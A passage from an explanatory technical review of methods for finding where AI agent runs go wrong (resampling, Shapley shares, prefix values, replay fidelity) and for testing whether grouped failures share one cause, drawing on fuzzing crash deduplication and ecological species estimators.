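| 3. Reviewer approves the outdated amount | 30% | 70 points | 45.5 |
| 4. Payment agent pays the approved amount | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 seems as important as step 2, although nothing went wrong in step 1. This is because resampling step 1 also makes the lookup agent and the reviewer decide again, and both go wrong in only 9% of reruns (0.3 × 0.3). To avoid blaming early steps for this, Shah picks the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, the *point of commitment*. Here that is step 3, the same step that Chen and colleagues' definition of inevitability gave.

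The effects also add up to 252 points, when the difference between certain failure and a 9% failure rate is only 91. *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, split those 91 points among the steps. The calculation holds some steps at their recorded actions, resamples the rest, and observes how much the failure rate rises when one more step is held. It averages this rise over every order in which the steps could be held:

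- If step 2 is held before step 3, the failure rate rises from 9% to 30%, or 21 points.
- If step 2 is held after step 3, it rises from 30% to 100%, or 70 points.

The average is 45.5 points. Step 3 gets the same share by the same calculation, and the steps that made no difference get nothing.

Shah tested the method on a synthetic model of this kind, with two steps that both had to go wrong for the run to fail and a third step that was irrelevant. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they totaled 0.909, against an exact value of 0.91. In another synthetic model, the point-of-commitment rule found the step where Shah had placed the cause. These tests show that the arithmetic works, but the method has not been checked against real failures with a known cause. In real runs, unlike in the synthetic models, holding one step fixed while another changes can produce a run that makes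 no sense, such as one where the lookup agent now reports $50 but the reviewer still says "approve $40".

Resampling also can't find mistakes that the agent always makes, a limitation that matters more to someone with many repeating failures. Suppose the lookup agent opens the old policy page every time. Resampling step 2 then changes nothing, so the Shapley calculation assigns 70 points to the reviewer and none to the lookup agent, even though opening the current page would fix the run. Finding such a mistake requires a correction from outside the agent.

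### The chance of success at every point

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where coding agents lose their chance of success. For a failed run, they define the *prefix value* as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given point with the steps it has left:

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps left}], \qquad \Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

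Here h_t is the history up to and including step t, B is the limit on the number of steps, and Δ_t is the value lost at step t. The losses over a failed run add up to the chance of success the agent had at the start. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss.

They also look for a *point of no return*, the earliest step from which the chance of success stays below 15% with 95% confidence. Seeing no successes in 24 continuations from a given step is enough to establish that the chance there is below 15%. This makes the inevitability definition measurable by requiring success to be unlikely rather than impossible.

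The main agent used the open model Qwen3.6-27B and attempted each of 150 software-repair tasks eight times. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes. The researchers took failed runs from these tasks, because an agent that always fails a task has no chance of success to lose. This choice excludes the most systematic failures, as resampling does for the same reason. The researchers were able to measure 47 of the failed runs in full.

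In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss. In one of these runs, the agent was working on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5. At step 6, it decided that the problem was in a different class and searched for that class. From the end of that step, it succeeded in 0 of 32. The search itself was harmless, but the agent now had the wrong idea of where the bug was.

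In the other 30 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. During a repair to SymPy, a mathematics library, 6 of 8 continuations from after step 5 succeeded, but the chance fell as the agent pursued a mistaken theory, and the run reached a point of no return at step 28. There is no good answer to which step caused such a failure, so grouping these runs by a single decisive step would sort them partly by chance.

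The largest loss usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. Most of the decisive steps were reads rather than edits, which is one reason they are hard to spot in a log.

Shen and colleagues then had four judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) name the first mistake in each run. Of their 162 labels, 7 fell at the largest drop, 67 before it and 88 after it. They also measured the chance of success directly before and after 95 different steps that the judges had labelled, and it did not fall at 64 of them. The two GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

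The judges did badly, though probably not as badly as these figures suggest. The researchers' simulations show that the full procedure finds the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time, so some of the judges' labels may have been counted as misses because the procedure had picked the wrong step. The direct measurements used at least 16 continuations on each side, and with 16 they would miss a real fall from 45% to 35% about a third of the time. But only 4 of the 95 steps had a measured fall of 20 points or more, and a second, weaker agent gave similar results.

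A judge can also correctly identify a mistake when the chance of success does not fall at that step. If the agent makes the same mistake in every continuation, its chance of success was already low before that step. A human annotator marked 10 of the measured steps, and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of them. The annotator looks for the first mistake, while the prefix value measures where this agent usually loses the task.

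### Why a restored run can differ from the original

All of these methods depend on getting back to the state the agent was in. Reusing the recorded model replies and tool calls removes the agent's own randomness up to the chosen step. The environment is harder to restore. Shen and colleagues started a fresh container for each of 94 runs, repeated the recorded commands, and compared the output and changed files with the record after every step. Before comparing, they masked values that always change, such as timestamps and temporary file names, and they accepted outputs with the same content in a different order.

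By that standard, 70 of the 94 runs (74%) replayed exactly. The other 24 failed as follows:

| Command at the first mismatch | Runs |
|---|---|
| Running a Python script | 7 |
| Running tests | 7 |
| Setting changes aside with Git | 5 |
| Writing a file | 5 |

In 22 of the 24, the printed output didn't match because it contained random tokens, generated names or items in an unpredictable order. The researchers dropped these runs. That protects the measurements, but a team that did the same would lose about a quarter of its failures and could miss a weakness that shows up mainly in unpredictable programs.

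A faithful restore needs the memory of running programs as well as the files. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), common coding agents undo file changes with Git but leave running programs in the sandbox unchanged, so a test server might still hold data from a step that was undone. For agents that operate a screen, the timing of the interface can also make a replay drift from the recorded run. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) retries such replays up to three times.

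Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a restored copy of a test environment can pass an ordinary check and still behave differently from the original run. They saved 24 states of an environment in which tools fail at random, and confirmed with a digital fingerprint that each restored copy matched the saved state. Five copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. When the researchers saved that too, all the differences disappeared.

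A team should therefore compare a restored copy with a separate run of the original, since copies can match one another and still all differ from the original. It is unknown how much such differences affect an agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp replaced the LLM with a fixed script that retried failed calls, and the final result was the same every time.

They also repeated three requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four comparable replies matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. A team that uses a hosted model therefore has to compare success rates over several continuations, because it cannot expect any single continuation to repeat.

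### Outside services and actions that cannot be undone

Restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine doesn't restore the live websites the agent used, which may respond differently during a replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia answered a request the first time but refused it during the replay because there had been too many requests. The refusal would cause a failure unrelated to the original one.

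Their system, SymTrace, reduces this problem by recording every reply from models and tools. During a replay, it returns the recorded replies until the chosen step, checks that each request matches the one on record, and only then contacts the live services. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores earlier replies from its log and combines them with a saved copy of the environment.

On 536 web agent failures, replaying with SymTrace reproduced the original failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for rerunning from scratch. The advantage was 25.7 points when the replay reused nine or more recorded steps, but only 9.8 points when it reused two or three, as most replays did. Everything after the chosen step still depends on the live services.

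Targeting the correction also helped. A method that picked a suspicious step and told the agent what seemed wrong repaired 20.15% of the failures with one replay per failure. The same kind of replay at a random step repaired 3.73%, and up to three complete reruns repaired 6.90%. Since the method chose both the step and the advice, we can't tell which mattered more. The experiment also had no placebo at the same step, although the low rate for random steps suggests chance recovery explains little of the gain.

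Replaying a payment against a live system would pay the customer again. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the agent has already done in outside systems. Protections against duplicate requests may not help, because an agent often issues a slightly different request after a restore, and a server that detects only exact repeats will treat it as new. Replays therefore belong in a test system where payments and emails are simulated, as in Canale and Soulis's back office. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools. If a failure involves an outside system that nobody can simulate, the log may be the only evidence.

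### How much to replay

The methods need very different numbers of continuations, which the table lists for one failure and for a thousand. The figures in the last row are for a run of 66 steps, with 20 random orderings of the steps and five continuations per measurement.

| Method | One failure | 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| One correction and its placebo, five replays each | 10 | 10,000 |
| Five candidate corrections and their placebos | 50 | 50,000 |
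| Prefix values, without extra replays to confirm the largest drop | 147 | 147,000 |
| Prefix values, full procedure | 276 | 276,000 |
| Shapley shares | about 6,600 | about 6.6 million |

A continuation is usually shorter than a full run. Those in Canale and Soulis's study averaged about six steps, because most started near the end of the run. Shen and colleagues' curves start at the beginning of the run, so they need more continuations, and each takes longer on average. Skipping the confirmation halves the number of continuations but lowers the chance of finding the exact decisive step from 28% to 16%.

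If a judge proposes five candidate steps, an engineer can avoid most of the 50 replays by trying each correction twice before running any placebos. A correction that works 80% of the time has a 4% chance of failing both attempts. The best candidate then gets five new replays and five placebos, bringing the total to 20 replays. Reusing its first two replays would make the correction look better than it is, because they helped select it.

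## Testing whether a group has one cause

When similar failures are grouped together, the idea that one weakness caused them all is a hypothesis. It usually rests on a language model's explanations of the runs, and models often misread runs. *VERSE* (2026), a system that repairs agents' harnesses, tested this with errors that the researchers had inserted at known steps. A model that read the runs identified the right step or a neighbouring one only 57.3% of the time.

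A tester can check whether a group of failures has one cause by building new tasks that contain the suspected trigger and seeing whether the same error occurs. A more direct check is to apply one fix to every failure in the group and compare the results with reruns without the fix.

### Recurrence in new tasks

Huang and colleagues test whether a failure recurs by using three sibling tasks for each new kind of failure. The siblings keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. For run 4 of the refund example, a sibling might ask the agent to cancel a delivery that comes sixth in a list cut off after five entries. The siblings must pass the same checks as any other test.

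The same agent then attempts each sibling, normally three times. A judge compares each run with the original explanation and correction, and counts only runs that show the same error. For example, if the original agent forgot to save a report, a run where the save operation fails does not count. A sibling counts once, even if several of its runs show the error.

The search proposed 239 explanations and tested 119 of them before its budget ran out.

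| Result in the siblings | Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Error recurs in at least two thirds of them | Agent behaviour | 20 (17%) |
| Error recurs in some, but fewer than two thirds | Weak | 26 (22%) |
| Error recurs in none | Task-specific | 48 (40%) |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | Unverified | 25 (21%) |

Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, 21% met the criterion and 51% recurred nowhere.

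### What "recurred nowhere" may mean

The verdict "task-specific" suggests that the agent struggled with something peculiar to the original task. The explanation may also have been wrong. If the agent in run 4 had really misread the order number, it would handle other shortened lists correctly. The agent may also fail earlier in some siblings for a different reason and never reach the trigger.

The result could also be due to chance. The next table shows how often each result would occur if the error appeared at a fixed rate whenever the trigger was present, assuming three siblings and three independent runs of each.

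| Error rate per run | Recurs in no sibling | Recurs in one | Recurs in two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 10% | 39% | 43% | 18% |
| 20% | 13% | 38% | 48% |
| 30% | 4% | 23% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 4% | 96% |

If chance alone were the reason half of the explanations never recurred, the typical error would have to appear in only about 7% of runs. A large search will find some errors that rare, but most of the errors it finds are probably more common. Rerunning the original task helps separate the possibilities. If the error returns there but not in the sibling tasks, either the explanation is wrong or the difficulty is specific to the original task. If the error doesn't return there either, the original failure may have been a rare event.

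The table also shows that the criterion is lenient. An error that appears in one run out of five meets it about half the time, so "agent behaviour" means that an error carries over to other tasks, not that it is frequent.

Recurrence does not confirm the trigger either, because every sibling contains it. Suppose an explanation attributes false reports of a refund to payment timeouts, but the agent makes such reports in any long conversation. Long siblings would reproduce the error with or without timeouts. Showing that the timeout matters would require siblings without one, which Huang and colleagues do not build.

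### Sibling results for whole groups

Each sibling test starts from one failure, and a group's results are those of its members. Only 161 of the 565 groups have a linked test, and only 33 have the verdict "agent behaviour". For the other 404 groups, the claim that the failures share a cause is based on how similar their explanations are.

Seven groups have more than one distinct test, and the verdicts differ in four of them. This is weak evidence that those groups mix causes, because two tests of the same error can disagree by chance. They would disagree 60% of the time for an error that appears in 20% of runs, and 8% of the time for one that appears in 50% of runs. Some of the differences may also come from tests with too few siblings. A better check would build siblings from several members of the same group and run each more often.

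### One fix for the whole group

Even strong evidence that an error recurs does not show that one correction would remove it everywhere. Testing this requires changing the agent and running it again. *Harness-R1* (2026) reports that when strong models were asked to edit a harness without rerunning the agent, their changes were plausible but produced unstable gains and sometimes made performance worse.

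An engineer can test the suspected cause of a single failure by correcting one step and replaying the run from there, as the debugging system *DoVer* (2025) does. To test a group, the engineer adds the fix to the harness and reruns every task from the beginning, because the repaired agent won't know in advance where it is about to go wrong. The engineer also reruns the same tasks without the fix, because some would succeed on the next attempt anyway.

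In this made-up example, a group contains 40 failures in which the refund agent told a customer that an existing order did not exist. The hypothesis is that the agent reads only the first page of results, and the fix is an instruction to open every page before answering.

| | Succeeds with the fix | Fails with the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on a plain rerun | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Fails on a plain rerun | 25 | 5 | 30 |
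| Total | 34 | 6 | 40 |

The fix gets credit for 34 − 10 = 24 failures. Without the plain reruns, the engineer would have credited it with all 34. Twenty-five tasks passed only with the fix and one passed only on the rerun, a split that would almost never occur by chance. The size of the effect is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 31 failures.

This range assumes 40 separate tasks. If the failures came from 13 tasks, outcomes within each task would tend to be similar and the range would be wider. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of retries on Python bugs, therefore resamples whole tasks rather than single failures to calculate its intervals. It counts unresolved retries as failures and excludes only those lost to harness errors.

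### Reading a partial result

If the fix always works on failures with this cause, 24 / 0.75 = 32 failures have it. Only 24 are credited to the fix because a quarter of the group recovers without help, including some failures that the fix would have cured. The eight failures without the cause would add two chance recoveries, which gives the observed total of 34.

The result also fits a group in which all 40 tasks share the cause and the fix works 85% of the time. Running each task five times with the fix distinguishes the two cases. If every task has an 85% chance of success, about one of the 40 will succeed in two or fewer of its five runs. If eight tasks have another cause and succeed 25% of the time, about seven will succeed that rarely. An engineer who finds seven such tasks should take them out of the group and look for a different cause.

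The gain is smaller when a group clearly mixes several causes. If 22 tasks had succeeded with the fix, the credit would be 12, which suggests that 16 failures have this cause and 24 have others.

These calculations assume that every failure has the same chance of recovering, which is rarely true. The agent solved 77 of Shen and colleagues' 150 coding tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. Rerunning each failure several times without the fix identifies the ones the agent almost never recovers from. For those, a few successes with the fix are strong evidence that it works.

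Runs that still fail after the fix may also be failing for a different reason, because a run can contain a second weakness. For example, the agent might now find the order but then stop at a payment timeout. *RELAY* (2026), which restores old software builds with reusable repair rules, compares how often a rule restored a build with how often it exposed a different failure. An engineer can check for new failures in the same way by recording the symptom of every run that still fails.

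A fix tests a suspected cause only if it takes effect. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), another system that revises harnesses, records before each rerun which tasks should improve and how to verify that the edit was triggered. In the refund case, the engineer would check whether the agent opened the later pages. If it did and still failed, the explanation is probably wrong for that run. If it ignored the instruction, a change to the search tool would be a better test.

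Failures grouped only by symptom often have different causes. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested ten models on handling technical incidents and sorted 1,948 failures into classes. In some failures, the agent never declared the incident resolved. These made up a quarter to a third of the failures of two GPT-6 models, which ran out of time, and over a third of those of Muse Spark 1.3, whose provider did not supply enough capacity. The paper concludes, "No single fix would help all ten models." Extra time might help the GPT-6 models, but Muse Spark needs more capacity from its provider.

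*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 50 episodes around the symptom "failed tool call" and identified a fix in 17. Maintainers changed the agent in four and something outside it, such as the configuration or the framework, in the other 13. The sample is small and exploratory, but a group named after this symptom would clearly need several fixes.

### Failures outside the group that also disappear

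The engineer should also try the fix on other groups. The first row of this table repeats the constructed case, and the other two are also invented.

| Group | Failures | Succeed on a plain rerun | Succeed with the fix | Credited to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports that the order does not exist | 40 | 10 | 34 | 24 |
| Agent refunds only some of the items | 20 | 3 | 17 | 14 |
| Agent stops after a payment timeout | 20 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

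Having the agent read every page removes most of the failures in the first two groups, so they share a cause and count as one weakness. The timeout group barely changes, so it remains separate. If all three groups had improved by similar amounts, the fix might have been too broad to show a shared cause. An instruction like "check your work", for example, can make an agent more careful whatever the cause of its failures.

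A fix can also break tasks that used to succeed, so the test should include some of those. *Harness-S* (2026) requires at least two distinct failed tasks for each suspected cause and tests each candidate fix on up to 30 tasks, including up to 10 that succeeded earlier. Running each earlier success once is not enough, because the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the fix and the team might blame the fix. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful web runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

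### Targeted repair against plain reruns

Luan and colleagues compared targeted repair with rerunning in *Repair or Resample?* (August 2026). They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, all running DeepSeek V4 Flash. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed.

They tried to repair each failure in several ways. Plain reruns started the task again, up to three times. In two variants, the agents also saw their failed answer and were asked either to reflect on it or to follow a critic's general advice. The targeted method from the previous section replays the run to a suspicious step and adds an instruction there. Fixed rules and a judge choose that step by looking for four symptoms, such as a violated constraint or repeated steps without progress.

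| Method | Attempts per failure | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | up to 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Rerun with reflection | up to 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Rerun with a critic's advice | up to 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Targeted repair | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |

The subtraction used above credits targeted repair with 71 recoveries. This may be too low, because the plain reruns had up to three attempts and the repair had one. The two methods also recovered mostly different failures, with 14 recovering under both, 94 only under targeted repair and 23 only under plain reruns. Because the repair missed most of the failures that plain reruns recovered, the 71 is a net count and doesn't identify which failures recovered because of the repair.

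The advantage was 21 percentage points on CrewAI but only 8 on AG2. The plain rerun rate also varied by failure type, from 4.35% for stalled progress to 9.60% for violated constraints. A team should measure the plain rerun rate separately for each group it tests instead of subtracting the same average for every group.

The study does not test whether the failures within a category share a cause. The instruction differed for each failure, and the paper does not report the targeted method's success by category. But it shows that people find it hard to agree on what went wrong. Three annotators labelled every failure independently, and a fourth reviewed their labels and made the final decision.

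| Decision | Agreement among the three annotators |
|---|---|
| Main category | Fleiss' κ 0.62 |
| Whether "repeated or stalled progress" was present | Fleiss' κ 0.37 |
| Exact point of failure, all three | 73.88% |
| Exact point of failure, at least two | 95.90% |

The kappa of 0.62 is hard to interpret. All three annotators chose the same main category in 85.63% of cases, so kappa could be that low only if at least 73% of their labels went to one category. But the largest category in the final list has 38% of the cases, and the fourth annotator made too few changes to explain the difference. The 73.88% agreement is easier to use. For about one failure in four, at least one annotator chose a different point, so two people may also disagree on whether a failure that remains after a fix is still the same one.

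### Shared fixes in studies of harness editing

The nearest published equivalents of the group test come from systems that revise a harness automatically. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) ran such a system for ten rounds on 89 command-line tasks. For every edit, a model recorded the suspected root cause, the tasks it expected to fix and the tasks it might break. The next round showed whether those predictions were right.

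| Prediction | Correct predictions (precision) | Changes foreseen (recall) | Random guessing, precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% and 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% and 5.4% |

The model was much better than chance at predicting which failures an edit would fix, but two thirds of the tasks it named still failed. Those tasks either had another cause or needed a better edit. The model had not named about half of the tasks that began to pass. These may have shared a cause with the named tasks or passed by luck, and the comparison cannot distinguish the two explanations because it did not include a rerun of the unchanged harness. Luck probably matters, since the random baselines imply that about six tasks began to pass in a typical round while about five began to fail.

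The same study suggests that different fixes can cure the same failures. Adding only the evolved memory raised the success rate by 5.6 points, only the new tools by 3.3, and only the new control code by 2.2. These gains sum to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained 7.3. The paper attributes this to the components all pushing the agent towards the same final checks. The gap is only about three tasks, so it could be noise, but a team that added up the failures each fix cured could count some of them twice.

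*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) applied one remedy to many different bugs in machine-learning programs written by agents. When agents were given a list of approaches that had already failed, they fixed 72.4% of bug streaks on the first attempt, compared with 41.4% without the list. The bugs had many causes, but in all of them the agent kept returning to approaches that had failed. They therefore count as one weakness if the team is repairing the agent, but not if it is repairing the programs.

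A fix can also look general because the engineer tested it on the failures that inspired it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, reran the system from *Agentic Harness Engineering* without the part that imports ready-made solutions. They let it revise the harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested that version on 34 others. Averaged over three models, the success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

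Across all 89 tasks, five attempts with the original harness also solved more tasks at least once (82.0%) than five attempts with a harness that was revised between attempts (79.0%). Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining failures come from the model, which no edit to the harness can fix. A group of failures that persists after every attempted fix may therefore still have one cause.

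A team can avoid the problem by writing the fix from ten members of a group and testing it on the other thirty. This is impossible for the 361 groups that contain only one failure. For those groups, the only further evidence would come from running sibling tasks with and without the fix.

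## Estimating how many distinct weaknesses there are

Testing a fix on a whole group takes many reruns, so a team with hundreds of groups can confirm only some of them. It must estimate how many of the rest are separate weaknesses, and how many weaknesses the search has not triggered. Software testers faced both problems in *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and collecting the ones that crash it.

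### Unique crashes and repaired bugs

A fuzzer can collect thousands of crashes in a day, most caused by the same few bugs. Testers commonly remove the duplicates with one of two rules. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, records each input's *edges*, the jumps it takes from one block of code to another. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), AFL treats a crash as unique if it takes an edge that no earlier crash took, or skips one that every earlier crash took. *Stack hashing* computes a short identifier from the most recent function calls before the crash, usually three to five, and counts crashes with the same identifier as one bug.

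*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* compared both rules with a count of bugs based on their fixes. The researchers fuzzed cxxfilt, a small program that decodes names in compiled C++ code, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique under AFL's rule. They built 812 versions of the program from its later history, one for each change to its source files, and ran every input on every version. When an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they assigned it to the bug which that change had fixed.

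| Counting method | Count | Count per repaired bug |
|---|---|---|
| AFL's rule | about 57,000 | about 6,300 |
| Hash of the last three calls | 595 | 66 |
| Fixes | 9 | 1 |

Stack hashing also hid some bugs. About 16% of the hashes came from more than one bug, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could discard the only evidence of a second bug. One of the nine bugs caused only two crashes, and other bugs produced the same hashes as both.

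Stack hashing can count too many bugs or too few, depending on how many calls the hash includes. Suppose a faulty function corrupts a piece of text and passes it to a second function, which passes it to a third, where the program crashes. Two different parts of the program can call the faulty function. A hash of the last three calls correctly gives one bug. A hash of the last five gives two, because it includes the part of the program that called the faulty function. A hash of the last two leaves out the faulty function, so it would merge this bug with any other that sends corrupted text to the second function.

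Counting by fixes takes judgment too. One change to cxxfilt imported a batch of corrections, which the researchers read and split into five. If they had counted it as one fix, their total would have been five bugs instead of nine. They could not identify why four inputs stopped crashing, and 98 others still crashed the newest version. These uncertainties are small next to a 66-fold overcount, but they would matter to someone choosing between a count of five and nine.

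Later tools came closer to the number of bugs. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) attributed overcounting to the irrelevant code that each input runs before crashing. Their tool, *Igor*, alters every crashing input so that it still crashes but runs as little code as possible, then groups the inputs by how similar their remaining code paths are. On 254,000 crashing inputs from 39 bugs, it formed 48 groups, while other methods gave counts at least ten times too high.

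Igor did less well in the later comparison by Herter and colleagues, where on many programs it both grouped different bugs together and split single bugs across several groups. One reason may be that its clustering step always returns at least two groups. Its developers therefore suggest also running a stack-hashing method and keeping whichever result has fewer groups. A method that counts well on one set of programs can need such corrections on another, so a team should test a grouping method on some of its own failures with known causes.

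### What carries over to agents

Counting by fixes also works for agents, because a harness has a version history too. A team can save its failed tasks, run them on later versions of the harness, and note the change at which each failure stops. The difficulty is the amount of computing. The cxxfilt check took about 46 million runs, but each ran a small program that behaves the same way every time. Running 1,244 agent failures five times on each of ten versions would take 62,200 agent runs, so most teams would have to check only a few failures from each group.

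AFL's rule has no useful equivalent for agent failures. If any new action in a trajectory made a failure unique, almost every failure would count as unique, because even two runs of the same task rarely take the same actions.

The uneven spread of crashes probably carries over to agent failures. Three of the nine bugs in cxxfilt caused 98% of the crashes. Every 24-hour run found those three, but no run found more than five of the others. A single search can therefore return thousands of failures and still miss rare weaknesses. The 1,244 agent failures that Huang and colleagues collected look much less concentrated, with at most 15 in any group. But the density constraint used to group them breaks up large groups, so the main weaknesses may be more common than the group sizes suggest.

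### How the grouping settings change the count

Huang and colleagues' density constraint has a similarity margin, and a larger margin makes their method split more groups. Without the constraint, only 23 groups remained. The next table shows the results for different margins.

| Failures collected | Margin | Groups | Groups with more than one failure | Groups shared between agent configurations |
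|---|---|---|---|---|
| 961 | 0.05 | 505 | 124 | 11 |
| 961 | 0.20 | 665 | 38 | 0 |
| 1,244 | 0.05 | 659 | about 165 | 13 |
| 1,244 | 0.02 | 565 | 204 | 27 |

Dividing the number of groups by the number of failures collected may be misleading, because some of those failures may not have been grouped. Huang and colleagues withheld every fourth failure before grouping when they measured accuracy, which leaves about 720 of the 961 or 933 of the 1,244, but they used every failure when they described a whole collection. The paper does not specify which procedure produced each group count.

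At a margin of 0.20, the group sizes strongly suggest that not all 961 failures entered the grouping. Of the 665 groups, 627 contain a single failure. If all 961 had entered, the other 38 groups would hold 334 failures, nearly nine each. That is very unlikely, because the largest group in the same collection had only 11 failures at a looser margin. If 720 entered, the 38 groups would hold about 93 failures, or 2.5 each. In that case, the method joined almost no failures, since it sorted about 720 of them into 665 groups.

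The same uncertainty applies to the main result. The number of groups, 565, is 45% of the number of failures if all 1,244 entered the grouping and 61% if 933 did.

Lowering the margin from 0.05 to 0.02 removed 94 groups and raised the number shared between configurations from 13 to 27. Agreement with the judge on withheld failures barely changed (89.3% and 88.5%), so it gives no reason to prefer either count. Huang and colleagues chose 0.02 because it found more shared groups at similar agreement. That is a sensible way to look for common patterns, but the count of 27 depends partly on the margin. Anyone who cites it as evidence that different agents have the same weaknesses should also cite the 13.

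A team that has confirmed some groups with a fix can use them to choose its margin more reliably. It can try several margins and keep the ones that group failures with the same fix and separate failures with different fixes. If several margins do this, the team should report the range of counts they give.

### Why counts per model do not rank models

Huang and colleagues also list the failures and groups for each of their 22 agent configurations. These are some of them:

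| Model | Harness | Failures | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Terminus 2 | 87 | 52 |
| GLM-5 | Terminus 2 | 72 | 35 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminus 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminus 2 | 55 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminus 2 | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Terminus 2 | 105 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Aider | 0 | 0 |

The table doesn't show that Kimi K3 is one of the weakest agents or that GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest, because the agents faced different tests. Each configuration had its own search, which wrote new tasks in response to that agent's failures and stopped at a different depth. The harness alone also affects the count. Sonnet 5 ran out of time on 46% of its runs under Terminus 2, compared with 12% to 13% under three other harnesses. Aider's zero more likely means that the search collected nothing than that the agent had no weaknesses, since the same model failed at least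 30 times in every other harness.

To compare the agents fairly, Huang and colleagues ran each one 18 times on the same five environments. They left out sibling tasks, which the search had built to reproduce a particular agent's failures. Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, at 22.2%, although the search for its failures had produced 52 groups. With 18 runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%.

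The replays also did not confirm the gaps between model versions. GLM-5 had almost six times as many groups as GLM-5.2, but a difference in their failure rates at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 45% of the time. For the two Opus models, the figure was 13%. With so few runs, the replays could reveal only large differences. The models may well differ, but the group counts cannot show whether they do.

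Fuzzing researchers have run into the same problem. In the cxxfilt experiment, AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The difference in the number of bugs was slight and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

### Estimating what the search has not found

Böhme (2018) pointed out in *STADS* that ecologists had worked on a similar question for decades. They trap insects in a forest, sort them into species, and estimate how many species they have not caught. In testing, a failure corresponds to an insect and a weakness to a species. The rare species in the sample provide almost all the information about how many remain uncaught, because an ecologist would catch the common ones in any case.

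The *Good–Turing estimator* gives the chance that the next failure will belong to a new group:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here n is the number of failures and f₁ is the number of singletons, the groups with one failure. If 1,000 failures include 60 singletons, the estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new group is 6%. This is because only the 60 singleton failures would have been new to the other 999. At that rate, a team should expect to collect about 17 more failures before it sees a new group.

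Böhme tried the estimator on AFL, counting the different paths that inputs took through the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours, 447 paths had occurred only once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, it was 0.8 in a million, and the expected wait for a new path had grown from 1.5 minutes to 15. These estimates help a tester decide when to stop.

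*Chao1* estimates the total number of species, including those that nobody has caught:

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

S is the number of groups found, and f₂ is the number of pairs, meaning groups with exactly two failures. With 1,000 failures in 120 groups, including 60 singletons and 20 pairs, the second term is about 90, so the estimate is about 210 weaknesses.

The estimate of 90 unseen weaknesses comes from the ratio of pairs to singletons. Suppose the rare weaknesses are all equally rare, and each appears λ times on average in a search of this size. By chance, the numbers that appear twice, once and never will be in the proportions λ²/2 to λ to 1. With 20 pairs and 60 singletons, λ is 2/3, and dividing 60 by 2/3 gives the 90 that never appeared. If some weaknesses are much rarer than others, more than 90 will be missing, which is why Böhme describes Chao1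 as a lower bound. The standard approximation for its sampling error gives a range of about 165 to 300 for the total number of weaknesses.

Böhme's extrapolation formula, applied to the same figures, predicts that a search continued to 2,000 failures would find about 44 more groups, for a total of 164. The chance that the next failure belongs to a new group would fall to about 3%. Ecologists usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the original sample.

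### How grouping errors distort the estimates

Both estimators depend on the number of singletons, and a grouping procedure that splits one weakness into several groups creates false singletons. Suppose 30 of the 60 singletons in the example really belong to larger groups. The correct count is then 90 groups, including 30 singletons and 20 pairs. The chance of a new group falls from 6% to 3%, and Chao1 falls from about 210 to about 112, which means that misplacing 3% of the failures had almost doubled the Chao1 estimate.

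Sorting species correctly is hard even for experts. Böhme cites a study in which specialists decided whether two pictures of bumblebees showed the same species, and were right only 60% of the time. It is no easier for a judge to decide whether two agent failures come from the same weakness.

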